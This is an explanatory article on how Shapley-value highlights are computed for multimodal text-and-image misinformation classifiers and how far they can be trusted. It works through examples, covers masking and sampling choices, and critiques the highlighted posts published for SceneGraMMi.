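# Shapley-value highlights in multimodal misinformation classifiers and how far they can be trusted

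## Multimodal misinformation classifiers and their highlights

A multimodal misinformation classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a social-media post's text and image together and returns a verdict, usually "fake" or "real". The verdict is based on a verdict score, most often the probability that the post is fake. Because the score alone gives a moderator no grounds for accepting it, developers often show a coloured copy of the post beside it, with colours marking the words and image regions that pushed the score up or down. The colours come from an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Many of these attributions are Shapley values, a tool from cooperative game theory that gives each part its average effect on the verdict score.

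Such highlights can be persuasive because they often fall on the words a person would have picked out. This doesn't show that the model used those words to reach its verdict, and researchers have been slow to test whether it did. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed explanation methods for multimodal models published between 2020 and early 2024 and found that evaluation of these methods was largely unsystematic.

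### From post to verdict score

In an invented example, a post has the caption "Flood water reaches Port Ellis town hall this morning" above a photograph of cars floating in front of a columned building. Port Ellis did flood that morning, to about ankle depth. The photograph is genuine, but it shows another town years earlier.

A classifier first splits a post's caption into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (a rare name such as "Ellis" may become two), and its photograph into a grid of square patches. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Two encoders, networks already trained on large collections of text or images, turn the tokens and patches into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, call the image embedding z_img and the text embedding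 z_text. A fusion step combines the two, and a final component, the classifier head, turns the combination into a verdict score, such as 0.91 for "fake".

Fusion can be early or late. In early fusion, the head h receives the concatenated image and text embeddings, so the verdict is h([z_img; z_text]). In late fusion, an image-only classifier and a text-only classifier each produce probabilities, and the head receives only those, so the verdict is h([p_img; p_text]). For the Port Ellis post, a late-fusion head would receive one probability for the image of the floating cars and another for the caption, neither of which contains the information needed to detect that the building is the wrong one.

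Early fusion keeps more information, but it does not guarantee a comparison between caption and photograph either. If the head is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, the caption and the photograph each contribute to the sum independently of the other. No choice of weights lets such a model detect, in general, that a true caption and a genuine photograph do not belong together. Yet logistic regression was one of the two best heads in Sharma and Patil's comparison, statistically tied with XGBoost, a tree-based method, on their main measure. Early fusion as a whole beat late fusion there by only about two percentage points (76.0% against 74.1% macro-precision, the share of correct verdicts for each label, averaged over the labels). Other early-fusion designs do allow words and patches to interact. *SceneGraMMi* (Joshi, Mavani and colleagues,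 2024), for example, passes tokens and patches through a single transformer.

In 2026, developers detect misinformation with both small trained classifiers like these and large vision-language models, which are general-purpose systems that take images and text and answer in words. In *The Paradigm Shift*, Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort the uses of these larger models into three groups: prompting a model as it is, retraining part or all of it for the task, and building it into a multi-step system that gathers and weighs evidence. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) simply prompted several models for a verdict on posts from a benchmark called MMFakeBench. Gemini-2.5-Pro was right on 86.7% of them and GPT-5.5 on 80.6%, though neither is still its developer's newest model. A much smaller model that Li and colleagues trained to call fact-checking and image-forensics tools reached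 83.2%. About 70% of the benchmark's posts are fake, so labelling every post "fake" would score about 70%.

Small classifiers are still used partly because they cost less to run. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that two small fine-tuned models beat every large model prompted without examples on a text-only task using 900 Reddit comments about false claims, at a fraction of the price per query. Small classifiers also suit Shapley values, because estimating them requires running the model on many partly masked copies of the same post. However, small classifiers transfer poorly to new datasets. When Sharma and Patil tested classifiers on a benchmark they had not been trained on, macro-precision was 8 to 36 points lower than for classifiers trained on that benchmark.

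### Where the evidence for a verdict lies

A post can mislead through false text, through a manipulated image, or through an out-of-context pairing, in which a genuine image carries a caption that misrepresents it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, built their benchmark of 11,000 image-text pairs around this division. False text makes up 30% of it, manipulated or AI-generated images 10%, mismatched pairs 30% and real posts the rest. (Their mismatched pairs also include some with an edited caption or image.)

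If the Port Ellis caption instead read "Dam above Port Ellis has burst" when no dam had burst, the post would mislead through its text. Most of the evidence against it would then be outside the post, in a statement from the water authority or a reporter's account. A highlight can colour the disputed words "dam" and "burst", but it cannot show the fact that refutes the claim.

When an image has been manipulated, the evidence can be in the post itself. If someone edits floating cars into a photograph of the real, ankle-deep flood, the edit may leave blending seams or odd noise in particular patches, and a highlight could in principle fall on them. But a classifier that has learned to spot AI-generated images has not necessarily learned to tell whether the news is true, because a generated image can accurately illustrate a true story. *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative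 AI Era* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) includes such images in its dataset of 15,154 Chinese news posts, which have separate labels for truth and for AI generation.

The original Port Ellis post is out of context. Its caption is true and its photograph is unaltered, but the pairing is misleading. *VERITE* (2023) reports that on datasets of this kind, image-only models averaged 53.6% accuracy and text-only models 52.5%, barely better than chance. Masking replaces part of an input with a neutral stand-in, so masking the photograph in this post leaves only an accurate caption. *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (2026) notes more generally that losing a modality can change whether the remaining content is true. A drop in the score after masking may therefore be what a good classifier should produce, because the masked post deserves a different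 verdict.

Real posts don't always fit neatly into this three-way division. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) classified misleading posts from X and found that images presenting the truth in a slanted way were among the most common types. The division still helps us judge highlights, because it specifies in advance which parts of a post a well-founded verdict would have to be based on.

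### Faithful, plausible, or neither

A single word's attribution can be calculated by subtraction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's output on the full input minus its output with that token replaced by a placeholder for missing content. If the Port Ellis post scores 0.91, and 0.71 with "flood" masked, then "flood" gets 0.20. This can be misleading when words overlap in meaning, because "water" may keep the score high even when "flood" is masked. Shapley values deal with this by averaging a word's effect over many combinations of visible and masked parts.

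Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. Suppose the classifier gave the Port Ellis post its 0.91 score because of a small logo in the corner, which many fake posts in its training data also carried. A highlight on the floating cars would then be plausible but unfaithful. A highlight on the logo would be faithful, though most people would find it baffling.

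Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that asking people to rate explanations can measure only plausibility, since anyone who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. They argue that checking whether highlights improve people's decisions does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected what the model did. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

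The logo is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but has no bearing on whether the post is true. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal marker on the scan.

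News data offer plenty of such cues. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of real and fake articles in which the agency name "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the real ones and 0.04% of the fake ones. If a classifier relied on that name, a highlight on "Reuters" would faithfully show a bad rule. After Verma removed the agency name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, a simple classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The remaining signal was editorial style, spread thinly over many words. On a separately built set of political claims, models trained on the collection ranked true and false statements at close to chance. Shortcuts spread over many words are hard to spot in highlights, because each word may receive little colour and the few brightest words may look reasonable.

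### Three claims people draw from a highlight

The weakest claim is that the coloured part affected the score. Supporting it requires changing that part and checking the score again. Erasing the brightest words and patches should change the score, while erasing the dullest should barely change it. Madsen and colleagues require both that the attribution predict the effect of the change and that the changed input be of a kind the model was trained on. Shapley highlights often fail the second condition. A classifier that was never trained on news photographs with a black square in the middle may react to the square itself, and that reaction is then mistaken for the importance of whatever the square covered.

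The stronger conclusion, that the model relied on relevant content, requires everything above and a standard of relevance fixed before anyone looks at the highlights. Without that standard, any sensible-looking word will count as a success. The conclusion also requires evidence against shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues point out that ordinary test data cannot supply this, because a shortcut works just as well there as the intended rule. The model should be tested on posts where the suspected shortcut is absent or suggests the wrong label, to see whether it still performs well and still depends on the same kind of content.

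*Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (2025) compares SHAP, the family of methods that estimate Shapley values for machine-learning models, with LIME, another attribution method. SHAP gave extra weight to "hoax" and LIME to "microchip", and the paper treats their broad agreement on such words as support for the reliability of the model's decisions. But two methods applied to the same model can agree perfectly even when the model relies on a shortcut, and "hoax" also appears in accurate reports that debunk one. A correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the model has identified the deception either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 69.8% when it also had to name the kind of deception. If its two answers never contradicted each other, then for about one post in six it correctly said the post was fake but named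 the wrong kind of deception.

The strongest claim is that the model reasoned about whether the post is true. To support it, the verdict would have to follow the facts when the wording suggests a different answer. Correcting the Port Ellis caption to name the town and year in the photograph should lower the score sharply, while rewriting the original caption in a calmer style should hardly change it. This would have to hold over many posts unlike the training data. For false text, the model would also need access to the relevant facts, either stored during training or retrieved at the time, and an experimenter would have to show that changing those facts changed the verdict.

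A highlight alone can supply very little of this, because it gives each part one number and cannot show that two parts contradict each other. Ai and colleagues describe a caption that announces a Category 5 hurricane above a video of calm weather. Colour on "hurricane" and on the still sky would fit a model that had detected the contradiction, but it would fit equally well if the model had learned separately that dramatic storm words and stock footage of blue skies are both common in fake posts. The rationale that Ai and colleagues ask for, by contrast, states which pieces of evidence support or contradict which others. It must be enough to justify the verdict, and the model must have used it.

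Evidence on these claims comes from individual highlighted posts, measurements over whole datasets, mathematical results about what one can infer from attributions, controlled tests on models whose workings the experimenter already knows, and experiments with people who see the highlights.

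## How Shapley values are computed for words and image regions

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group earns by working together. To apply it to a classifier, an analyst treats the parts of a post (tokens, image regions or whole modalities) as players and divides the verdict score among them. Any subset of the players is a coalition. To evaluate a coalition, the analyst masks all the other players and runs the classifier on what remains. The value function, v, assigns each coalition a number, usually the verdict score from that run.

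The Shapley value averages a player's effect on the score over every order in which the players could appear one after another. For player i among n players, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S ranges over every coalition without i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the score when i joins S.

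### A post with three players

Take a post with the caption "Dam burst" above a photograph of a torrent. Call the word "burst" a, the word "dam" b, and the photograph, as a single region, r. An invented classifier gives these probabilities that the post is fake:

| Visible players | Verdict score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| a | 0.60 |
| b | 0.50 |
| r | 0.50 |
| a and b | 0.70 |
| a and r | 0.80 |
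| b and r | 0.50 |
| a, b and r | 0.90 |

The effect of "burst" grows with what is already there. It adds 0.10 to an empty post, 0.20 once "dam" is visible, 0.30 once the photograph is visible and 0.40 once both are. With three players, the weights for those four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley value of "burst" is 0.10/3 + 0.20/6 + 0.30/6 + 0.40/3 = 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.05 for "dam" and 0.10 for the photograph. Going through all six orders leads to the same averages:

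| Order of appearance | "burst" adds | "dam" adds | Photograph adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| burst, dam, photograph | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| burst, photograph, dam | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| dam, burst, photograph | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| dam, photograph, burst | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| photograph, burst, dam | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| photograph, dam, burst | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

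The three values add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.90 for the full post and 0.50 for the fully masked one. Simple subtraction, which masks one player at a time in the full post, would give 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20. These add up to 0.70 because subtraction counts each joint effect once for every player involved.

The photograph's 0.10 is easy to misread. Alone or beside "dam", the photograph changes nothing. It adds 0.20 whenever "burst" is already visible, and "burst" comes before it in half of the orders. In a different classifier the photograph might add a flat 0.10 to every coalition, and its highlight would have exactly the same colour. (Interaction indices, which score pairs of players, can tell these two classifiers apart.)

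*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022), which describes a much-used procedure for image-text models, has a misprint in the normalising factor of its Shapley formula, with (n − 1)! where n! belongs. Taken literally, the formula makes every value n times too large. In this example, the values would be 0.75, 0.15 and 0.30, with a sum of 1.20. The ratios between players stay correct, so the error would not change the modality shares computed from them.

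### The four properties, and what they leave open

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, restate Shapley's result that exactly one way of dividing the score has four properties.

Efficiency means that the values add up to the score of the full post minus the score of the fully masked one. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* calls the second score the base value. A classifier trained mostly on fake posts might give a fully masked post 0.85. The values for all the words and regions in a real post that scores 0.90 would then sum to only 0.05. If the display scales its colours to the largest value, that post will look as vivid as one whose values sum to 0.40.

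Under symmetry, two players that have the same effect on every coalition get the same value. If "flood" and "water" each raise the score by 0.20 on their own, but adding the second word after the first raises it no further, each word gets 0.10. Subtracting the score without a word from the full score would give both words zero.

Under the dummy property, a word that doesn't change the score in any coalition gets a Shapley value of zero. A word that does change the score can also get zero. If it raises the score by 0.20 in half of the orders and lowers it by 0.20 in the other half, the changes average to zero, and the word stays uncoloured despite its strong effect on the classifier.

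By additivity, if a developer averages the verdict scores of two classifiers, the value of "burst" for the combined score is the average of its values for the two classifiers. Parcalabescu and Frank also rely on this property to average values over many posts.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they derive the same formula from a slightly different list of rules. One rule is consistency, which means that if a developer retrains the classifier so that "burst" adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the word's value must not fall. They show that any method that divides the score among the parts of an input but isn't based on Shapley values will break this rule or the rule that the parts add up.

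These proofs show that once v is fixed, only one division has these properties. They do not establish what v should be, so they do not prove that Shapley values are the one correct explanation of a model, as is sometimes assumed. Mayer and Wüthrich explicitly set aside the choice of v and work with a value function that someone else has already chosen.

### What the analyst has to choose

Each of the following rows is a defensible way to explain the same classifier's verdict on the same post. The figures are rounded.

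| Choice | "burst" | "dam" | Photograph | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "fake" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "real" | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Log-odds of "fake" | 1.24 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 2.20 |
| Photograph in two halves, both needed | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Photograph in two halves, either enough | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Another stand-in for the photograph | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

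The first step is to choose the players. For text, these are usually tokens, though an analyst may join the pieces of a rare name into one player. Images can be divided in more ways. Parcalabescu and Frank usually cut a photograph into 16 square patches, while *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a 12-by-12 grid. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides images into superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour that follow visible edges. Others use a segmentation model to outline whole objects and make each object a player.

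*MorphoSHAP* (2026) groups regions by shape and turns the result into a sentence, for instance that a large complex structure and a medium rectangular one mainly support the prediction. It uses fixed rules to write the sentence from the Shapley values, so the sentence is faithful to them, with no language model to add anything. This doesn't show that the values are faithful to the classifier.

The two rows with a divided photograph show that the choice of regions can change the image's total importance relative to the words, even for the same classifier. If the classifier needs both halves to recognise the torrent, cutting the photograph in two raises its total from 0.10 to 0.13. If either half is enough, the cut lowers the total to 0.07.

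Researchers agree least about how to mask. Lundberg and Lee define v as the model's expected output given the visible parts. For the example post with its photograph hidden, this means averaging the score over all the photographs that might plausibly accompany the words "Dam burst". Those photographs are hard to generate, so Lundberg and Lee offer two simplifications. The first is to fill the gap with photographs drawn at random from a background collection, which treats words and images as unrelated. The second is to insert a single average image, which also assumes that the model is linear.

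If a hidden photograph is replaced with photographs that are likely given the visible words, the word "burst" can earn credit simply because it makes a torrent in the photograph more probable. This can't happen with random photographs. Most work on image-text models instead uses one neutral stand-in, such as a black patch or a padding token, the filler used to bring inputs to equal length. In the last row of the table, a different stand-in raises the caption-only score from 0.70 to 0.80. The photograph's Shapley value then falls by a third, although the full post still scores 0.90.

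The analyst must then choose whether to measure the score as a probability or in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. In log-odds, a step from 0.50 to 0.60 counts as 0.41 and a step from 0.80 to 0.90 as 0.81, so players that raise an already high score receive a larger share. In the example, the share of "dam" rises from 12.5% to about 16%. The difference between the scales is far larger near certainty. A word that lifts the score from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 in probability but 2.31 in log-odds, more than all three players in the example combined. The most commonly used SHAP library does not convert probabilities to log-odds by default, and it leaves both this choice and the masking method to the analyst.

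When a classifier has only two classes, it does not matter which one is explained, because the Shapley values for "real" are those for "fake" with the signs reversed. The choice matters for a classifier that distinguishes false text, manipulated images and mismatched pairs, because each label has its own set of values. A region that raises the probability of "manipulated image" may lower that of "mismatched pair". Readers therefore cannot interpret a highlight unless they know which class it explains and what its colours mean.

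### Estimating the values from a sample

Three players have eight coalitions, and n players have 2^n, so a post with 40 players has about 1.1 trillion. Running the classifier on one masked copy of the post for each coalition would take about 35 years at a thousand copies per second.

Some models allow shortcuts. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of input x_i is its weight times the difference between x_i and its average. This would also apply to a logistic-regression head, on the log-odds scale. For decision trees, including those in XGBoost, TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to shorten the computation. Mayer and Wüthrich note that it usually gives different values from the sampling methods, mainly because it treats missing inputs differently. But the inputs to such a head are the numbers in the embeddings, so these shortcuts score those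 numbers rather than words or image patches. To score words and patches, the analyst has to mask parts of the post and rerun the encoders each time.

The simplest sampling method draws a random order, reveals the players one by one and records how much each adds. It repeats this for more orders and averages the results. A common refinement follows each order with its reverse. ModelOriented, which publishes R packages, describes a cycle that starts from the full input, switches the p players off one by one, then switches them back on in the same order. Each cycle takes 2p + 1 model runs and measures every player twice, once early and once late.

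Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single cycle gives the exact values if the score contains no interactions among three or more players. The probabilities in the example meet that condition. In the order burst, dam, photograph, the three players add 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, and in the reverse order they add 0.40, 0.00 and 0.00. The averages are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10, as before.

On the log-odds scale, the same scores contain a three-way interaction, so the shortcut fails. That cycle now gives the photograph 0.67 and "dam" 0.22, which makes the photograph look three times as important. A cycle that starts with the order burst, photograph, dam gives 0.49 and 0.41, which makes them look nearly equal. The true values are 0.61 and 0.34. Two people who run the same software on the same post could get visibly different highlights just because their random numbers differed. They couldn't detect the problem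 from the totals, because the values from either cycle add up to exactly 2.20.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the same values by regression. It runs the classifier on a sample of coalitions and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the set of visible players. The fit must exactly reproduce the scores of the full post and the fully masked post. For every other coalition S, it weights the error by (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With 40 players, a coalition with one player visible or one hidden has a weight of 0.025, while a coalition with 20 visible has a weight below one trillionth. If the fit uses every coalition, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

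The linear model also shows how much a highlight leaves out. In the example, the values of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10 predict a score of 0.75 when only "burst" is visible, but the classifier gives 0.60. They predict 0.65 for "dam" with the photograph, but the classifier gives 0.50. The prediction is wrong for all six coalitions between the empty post and the full one. Anyone who uses the colours to predict the effect of deleting a word will be misled here, even though the Shapley values are exact.

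*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared regression with averaging over sampled orders on two decision trees, one with 10 inputs and one that used 3 of its 100 inputs. Regression gave much more accurate estimates. More recently, Mayer and Wüthrich prefer pairing each sampled order with its reverse, partly because this method has a further mathematical property that the regression version lacks.

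With either method, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Mayer and Wüthrich checked this for KernelSHAP on an artificial function of four players. They drew samples of between 256 and 65,536 coalitions, repeating each draw 1,000 times, and their formula predicted the spread of the estimates well even at 256. This was an easy test, since four players have only 16 coalitions and even the smallest sample covered them many times over. Estimating a heatmap with 40 players from a few hundred runs is much harder.

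Existing methods can estimate this uncertainty. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) provides confidence intervals and a rule for when to stop sampling. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) avoids drawing the same coalition twice and estimates the variance of each value. Without confidence intervals, a moderator can't tell a faint but real effect from noise. A display that had them could leave uncoloured any word whose interval includes zero.

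### The MM-SHAP procedure, step by step

Parcalabescu and Frank built MM-SHAP for models that judge whether a caption fits an image, so it explains a score for how well the two match. The steps are the same for a classifier that returns a probability of "fake".

The program counts the caption's tokens and cuts the image into a similar number of patches, so longer captions lead to more and smaller patches. Most images in the data get 16 patches, in a four-by-four grid. The program then draws 2p + 1 coalitions at random, where p is the total number of tokens and patches. One cycle through an order and its reverse would take the same number of runs, although the paper describes the method only as random sampling. For captions of ordinary length, p is around 40, so each image-caption pair takes about 81 runs.

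For each coalition, the program replaces the hidden words with the model's own mask token and sets the pixels of the hidden patches to zero before the image enters the model. LXMERT, one of the tested models, first extracts image features with a separate object-detection network, and features from one region can carry information about its neighbours. Blacking out the pixels beforehand prevents hidden content from leaking through these features. The program runs the model on every masked copy and estimates a Shapley value for each token and patch. Special tokens, which mark the start of the text or separate its parts, always get a value of zero because they collect information from both modalities and belong to neither.

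In the resulting pictures, blue parts raise the match score and red parts lower it. The method was built to calculate modality shares, which come from adding up the absolute Shapley values for the words and for the patches separately.

The grid is coarse for highlighting, since each patch is 125 pixels across on a photograph 500 pixels wide. In the Port Ellis post, a floating car could easily share a patch with the columns of the town hall behind it, and a small logo would fill only a corner of one. A bright patch could not show which of these the classifier had used. The grid also depends on the caption, so lengthening the caption can change the regions even if the photograph stays the same. Comparisons made before and after correcting a caption should keep the grid fixed, or part of the difference may come from the new regions.

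On a Titan X graphics card, one image-text pair took 2 seconds with ALBEF, 3 with CLIP and 15 with LXMERT, which had to extract image features again for every masked copy. Parcalabescu and Frank considered about 81 runs enough for averages over a dataset, where random errors largely cancel. For the individual heatmaps they printed, they used ten times as many, which should cut the random error to about a third. Anyone who uses the default setting to explain a single post is therefore relying on fewer samples than its designers thought adequate for that purpose.

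Averaging cancels errors only if they keep their signs, but the modality shares are computed from absolute values. A patch with no effect therefore contributes a small positive amount in every post, from noise alone.

Larger models and finer grids require more computation. Zhu and colleagues treat each of 144 patches as a player in models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They run the model on 1,000 randomly masked copies of the image, train a small neural network to imitate its scores on them, and estimate the Shapley values from the small network. One explanation still takes about 150 to 200 seconds on four RTX 4090 cards. The small network also adds a source of error, because the values describe the large model only as far as the imitation is accurate. For image captioning, SHAP's *Explaining Image Captioning (Image to Text) using Azure Cognitive Services* suggests that 300 to 500 runs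 often give a detailed map. In that method, more runs also produce finer regions, so the number of runs affects both which areas can be highlighted and how accurate the highlighting is.

### Models that answer in words

A large vision-language model generates its answer one token at a time instead of using a classifier head. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an analyst can use the probability of the token the model generated as the score. If the answer is the single word "fake", the calculation is the same as for a classifier.

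When an answer has several output tokens, each input token has a separate Shapley value for every one of them, so these values have to be combined. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) first divide each input's value for an output token by the sum of all inputs' absolute values for that token, which gives ratios between −1 and 1. They then average each input's ratios over the whole answer. They use 36 patches for most images in this paper because prompts make the text longer.

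This averaging gives every output token equal weight. Suppose "flood" has a value of 0.30 out of a total of 0.60 for the output "fake", and 0.001 out of a total of 0.01 for the full stop after it. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.1, and their average is 0.3. The full stop counts as much as the verdict, even though it hardly depended on the post. The averages also no longer add up to any difference in score. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), a study of speech recognition from sound and video, instead keeps the full matrix, with a row for each input feature and a column for each output token. For a misinformation verdict, the column of interest is usually the one for "fake" or "real".

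Another option is to score the answer as a whole. Zhu and colleagues use the probability of the complete answer given the image and the question. They mask only the image, so their values can rank patches but cannot compare the image with the text. Gu and colleagues use the probability of the answer's first token. Both methods need probabilities from the model, so they cannot be used with commercial services that return only text.

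*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds constant a response the model has already written, including its reasoning, and measures how far the response's log-probability drops when the image, the prompt or both are masked. With only two players, exact Shapley values need just four scores. The image's value is the drop with the image masked, plus the drop with both masked, minus the drop with the prompt masked, all divided by two. In the "Dam burst" example, using plain probabilities, the drop is 0.20 with the photograph masked, 0.40 with the caption masked and 0.40 with both masked. The photograph gets 0.10 and the caption 0.30, which agrees with the three-player values.

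Attribution is harder for a model that writes out its reasoning before its label than for an ordinary classifier. If the model first writes that the building in the photograph isn't Port Ellis town hall and then writes "fake", the word "fake" follows almost entirely from the sentence before it. An attribution for that word alone may highlight little of the photograph, even if the photograph prompted the sentence. Yuan and colleagues found such a case using a method based on the model's internal signals. The answer depended on an officer's cap, but direct attribution ranked the cap's patch 164th out of 176. When they also traced influence through the written reasoning, the patch ranked 2nd. An analyst should therefore state whether the reasoning stayed fixed while the input was masked.

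### How attention, gradients and LIME differ

Every transformer already computes attention weights, which control how much of each token's content the model mixes into the others. It computes them at every layer and in many parallel units called heads, so developers who want a single heatmap must combine them somehow. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a token with a low weight can still have a large effect on the output, and that the attention maps they examined have no negative values. When one word in a caption was wrong for the image, CLIP's attention-based scores for it were similar to those for the correct word. A Shapley value could at least have shown whether the wrong word raised or lowered the match. Attention maps may still be useful for studying how a model moves information around, but they do not measure how removing a word would change the verdict.

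Gradients measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each input. They take little compute, because one backward pass through the network covers all inputs, but they require access to the model's internals. Slightly changing a pixel also differs from removing an object. Integrated gradients partly address this by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies the method to a vision-language model in eight steps, starting from a black image and padding tokens. The method therefore still requires choosing a neutral stand-in, here called the baseline. Gu and colleagues argue that masking is a better foundation for faithful explanations because it tests the model's response directly, although it needs far more runs.

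LIME, the method closest to KernelSHAP, also masks parts of the input at random and fits a linear model to the scores, but it weights the masked copies differently. Its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb to favour copies that resemble the original post. Lundberg and Lee show that the results then generally aren't Shapley values and may not add up to the score. If LIME used only the immediate neighbourhood of the "Dam burst" post, where at most one player is missing, it would give 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20, the same as subtraction. A wider neighbourhood would give other numbers. The narrow LIME results and the Shapley values are both valid, but LIME with a narrow setting describes small edits to this post, while Shapley values also count what happens when most of the post is gone.

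## Published examples of highlighted posts

Developers of misinformation classifiers often publish highlights for a few posts and describe which parts are coloured. Joshi and colleagues did this for their 2024 classifier, SceneGraMMi, using Shapley values on two posts. They took the highlights as evidence that the model identifies the important content in both text and image. Their paper also includes accuracy tests and an error analysis, which readers can compare with the highlights.

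### How SceneGraMMi reaches a verdict

One of SceneGraMMi's two branches is an early-fusion transformer. It takes tokens from BERT, a Google language model, and image patches of 16 by 16 pixels as input.

The other branch takes scene graphs as input, which list the objects in a text or image, their attributes, and the relations between them. For the Port Ellis post, the text graph might link "water" to "town hall" through "reaches", and the image graph might link "car" to "building" through "in front of". The image graph would probably not include the town's name, so it would not reveal the mismatch. Pretrained programs generate the graphs, and a small neural network turns each one into an embedding. The classifier head then combines the two branches.

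Both highlighted posts come from a dataset of political news with labels from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It is small, with 748 posts for training and 188 for testing. SceneGraMMi classified 94.4% of the test posts correctly, while labelling every post "real" would give 58.5%. Joshi and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Approximate loss, in posts |
|---|---|---|
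| Full model | 94.4% | – |
| No image scene graph | 91.5% | 5 |
| No image in the transformer | 90.6% | 7 |
| No text scene graph | 87.7% | 13 |
| No text in the transformer | 85.0% | 18 |

The model still had the text scene graph when the text was removed from the transformer, so the 85.0% is not an image-only score, and removing the text everywhere could lower accuracy further. The same applies to the image, whose contribution to the transformer amounts to about seven posts. The ablations support the view that text matters more than images on this dataset, but they don't show which words matter. A model that relied mainly on the names of news outlets would also lose accuracy without the text.

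### The debate and the speech

The first highlighted post has an image of a man speaking at a presidential debate. Orange and red mark content that counted towards "real", and blue and green mark content that counted towards "fake". According to Joshi and colleagues, the model identifies the man and the fact that he is speaking on Fox News and TPM (Talking Points Memo, a US political news site). In the text, the highlights fall on "TPMtv" and "Ronald Reagan", which Joshi and colleagues describe as the name of a male speaker.

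The second post has an image of a public speech. The highlights cover the speaker and the slogan "Stand Up for Women" in the image, and the word "Abortion" in the text. Joshi and colleagues call this word relevant to the women's rights issue under discussion, and conclude that the model is "able to identify and abstract away important information from both modalities" before it classifies a post.

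### From coloured regions to a conclusion

Colour on the region around the man means that masking it changed the score, not that the model identified a man. The same patches may also contain a lectern, a dark suit or part of a channel's logo. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (2023) points out that the pixels in a square don't necessarily belong to one meaningful part of the picture. An experimenter could replace the man with a woman, or remove him, and keep the rest of the image unchanged. If the score stayed the same, the model probably hadn't used the fact that a man was speaking.

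The highlighted name "Ronald Reagan" matches the highlighted person only loosely, though it looks like support from the text. Fox News went on air in 1996, twelve years after Reagan's last presidential debate, so the speaker in the image must be someone else. The only link is that Reagan and the speaker are both men, so the name of almost any male politician would have matched equally well.

The word "abortion" is central to the topic of its post, but it appears in both true and false posts about abortion, so it has no bearing on whether this one is true. The word could still predict the label by coincidence. If 9 of 12 training posts about abortion happened to be fake, a model would gain accuracy by treating the word as a sign of fakery. Such coincidences are likely for many topics in a training set of 748 posts.

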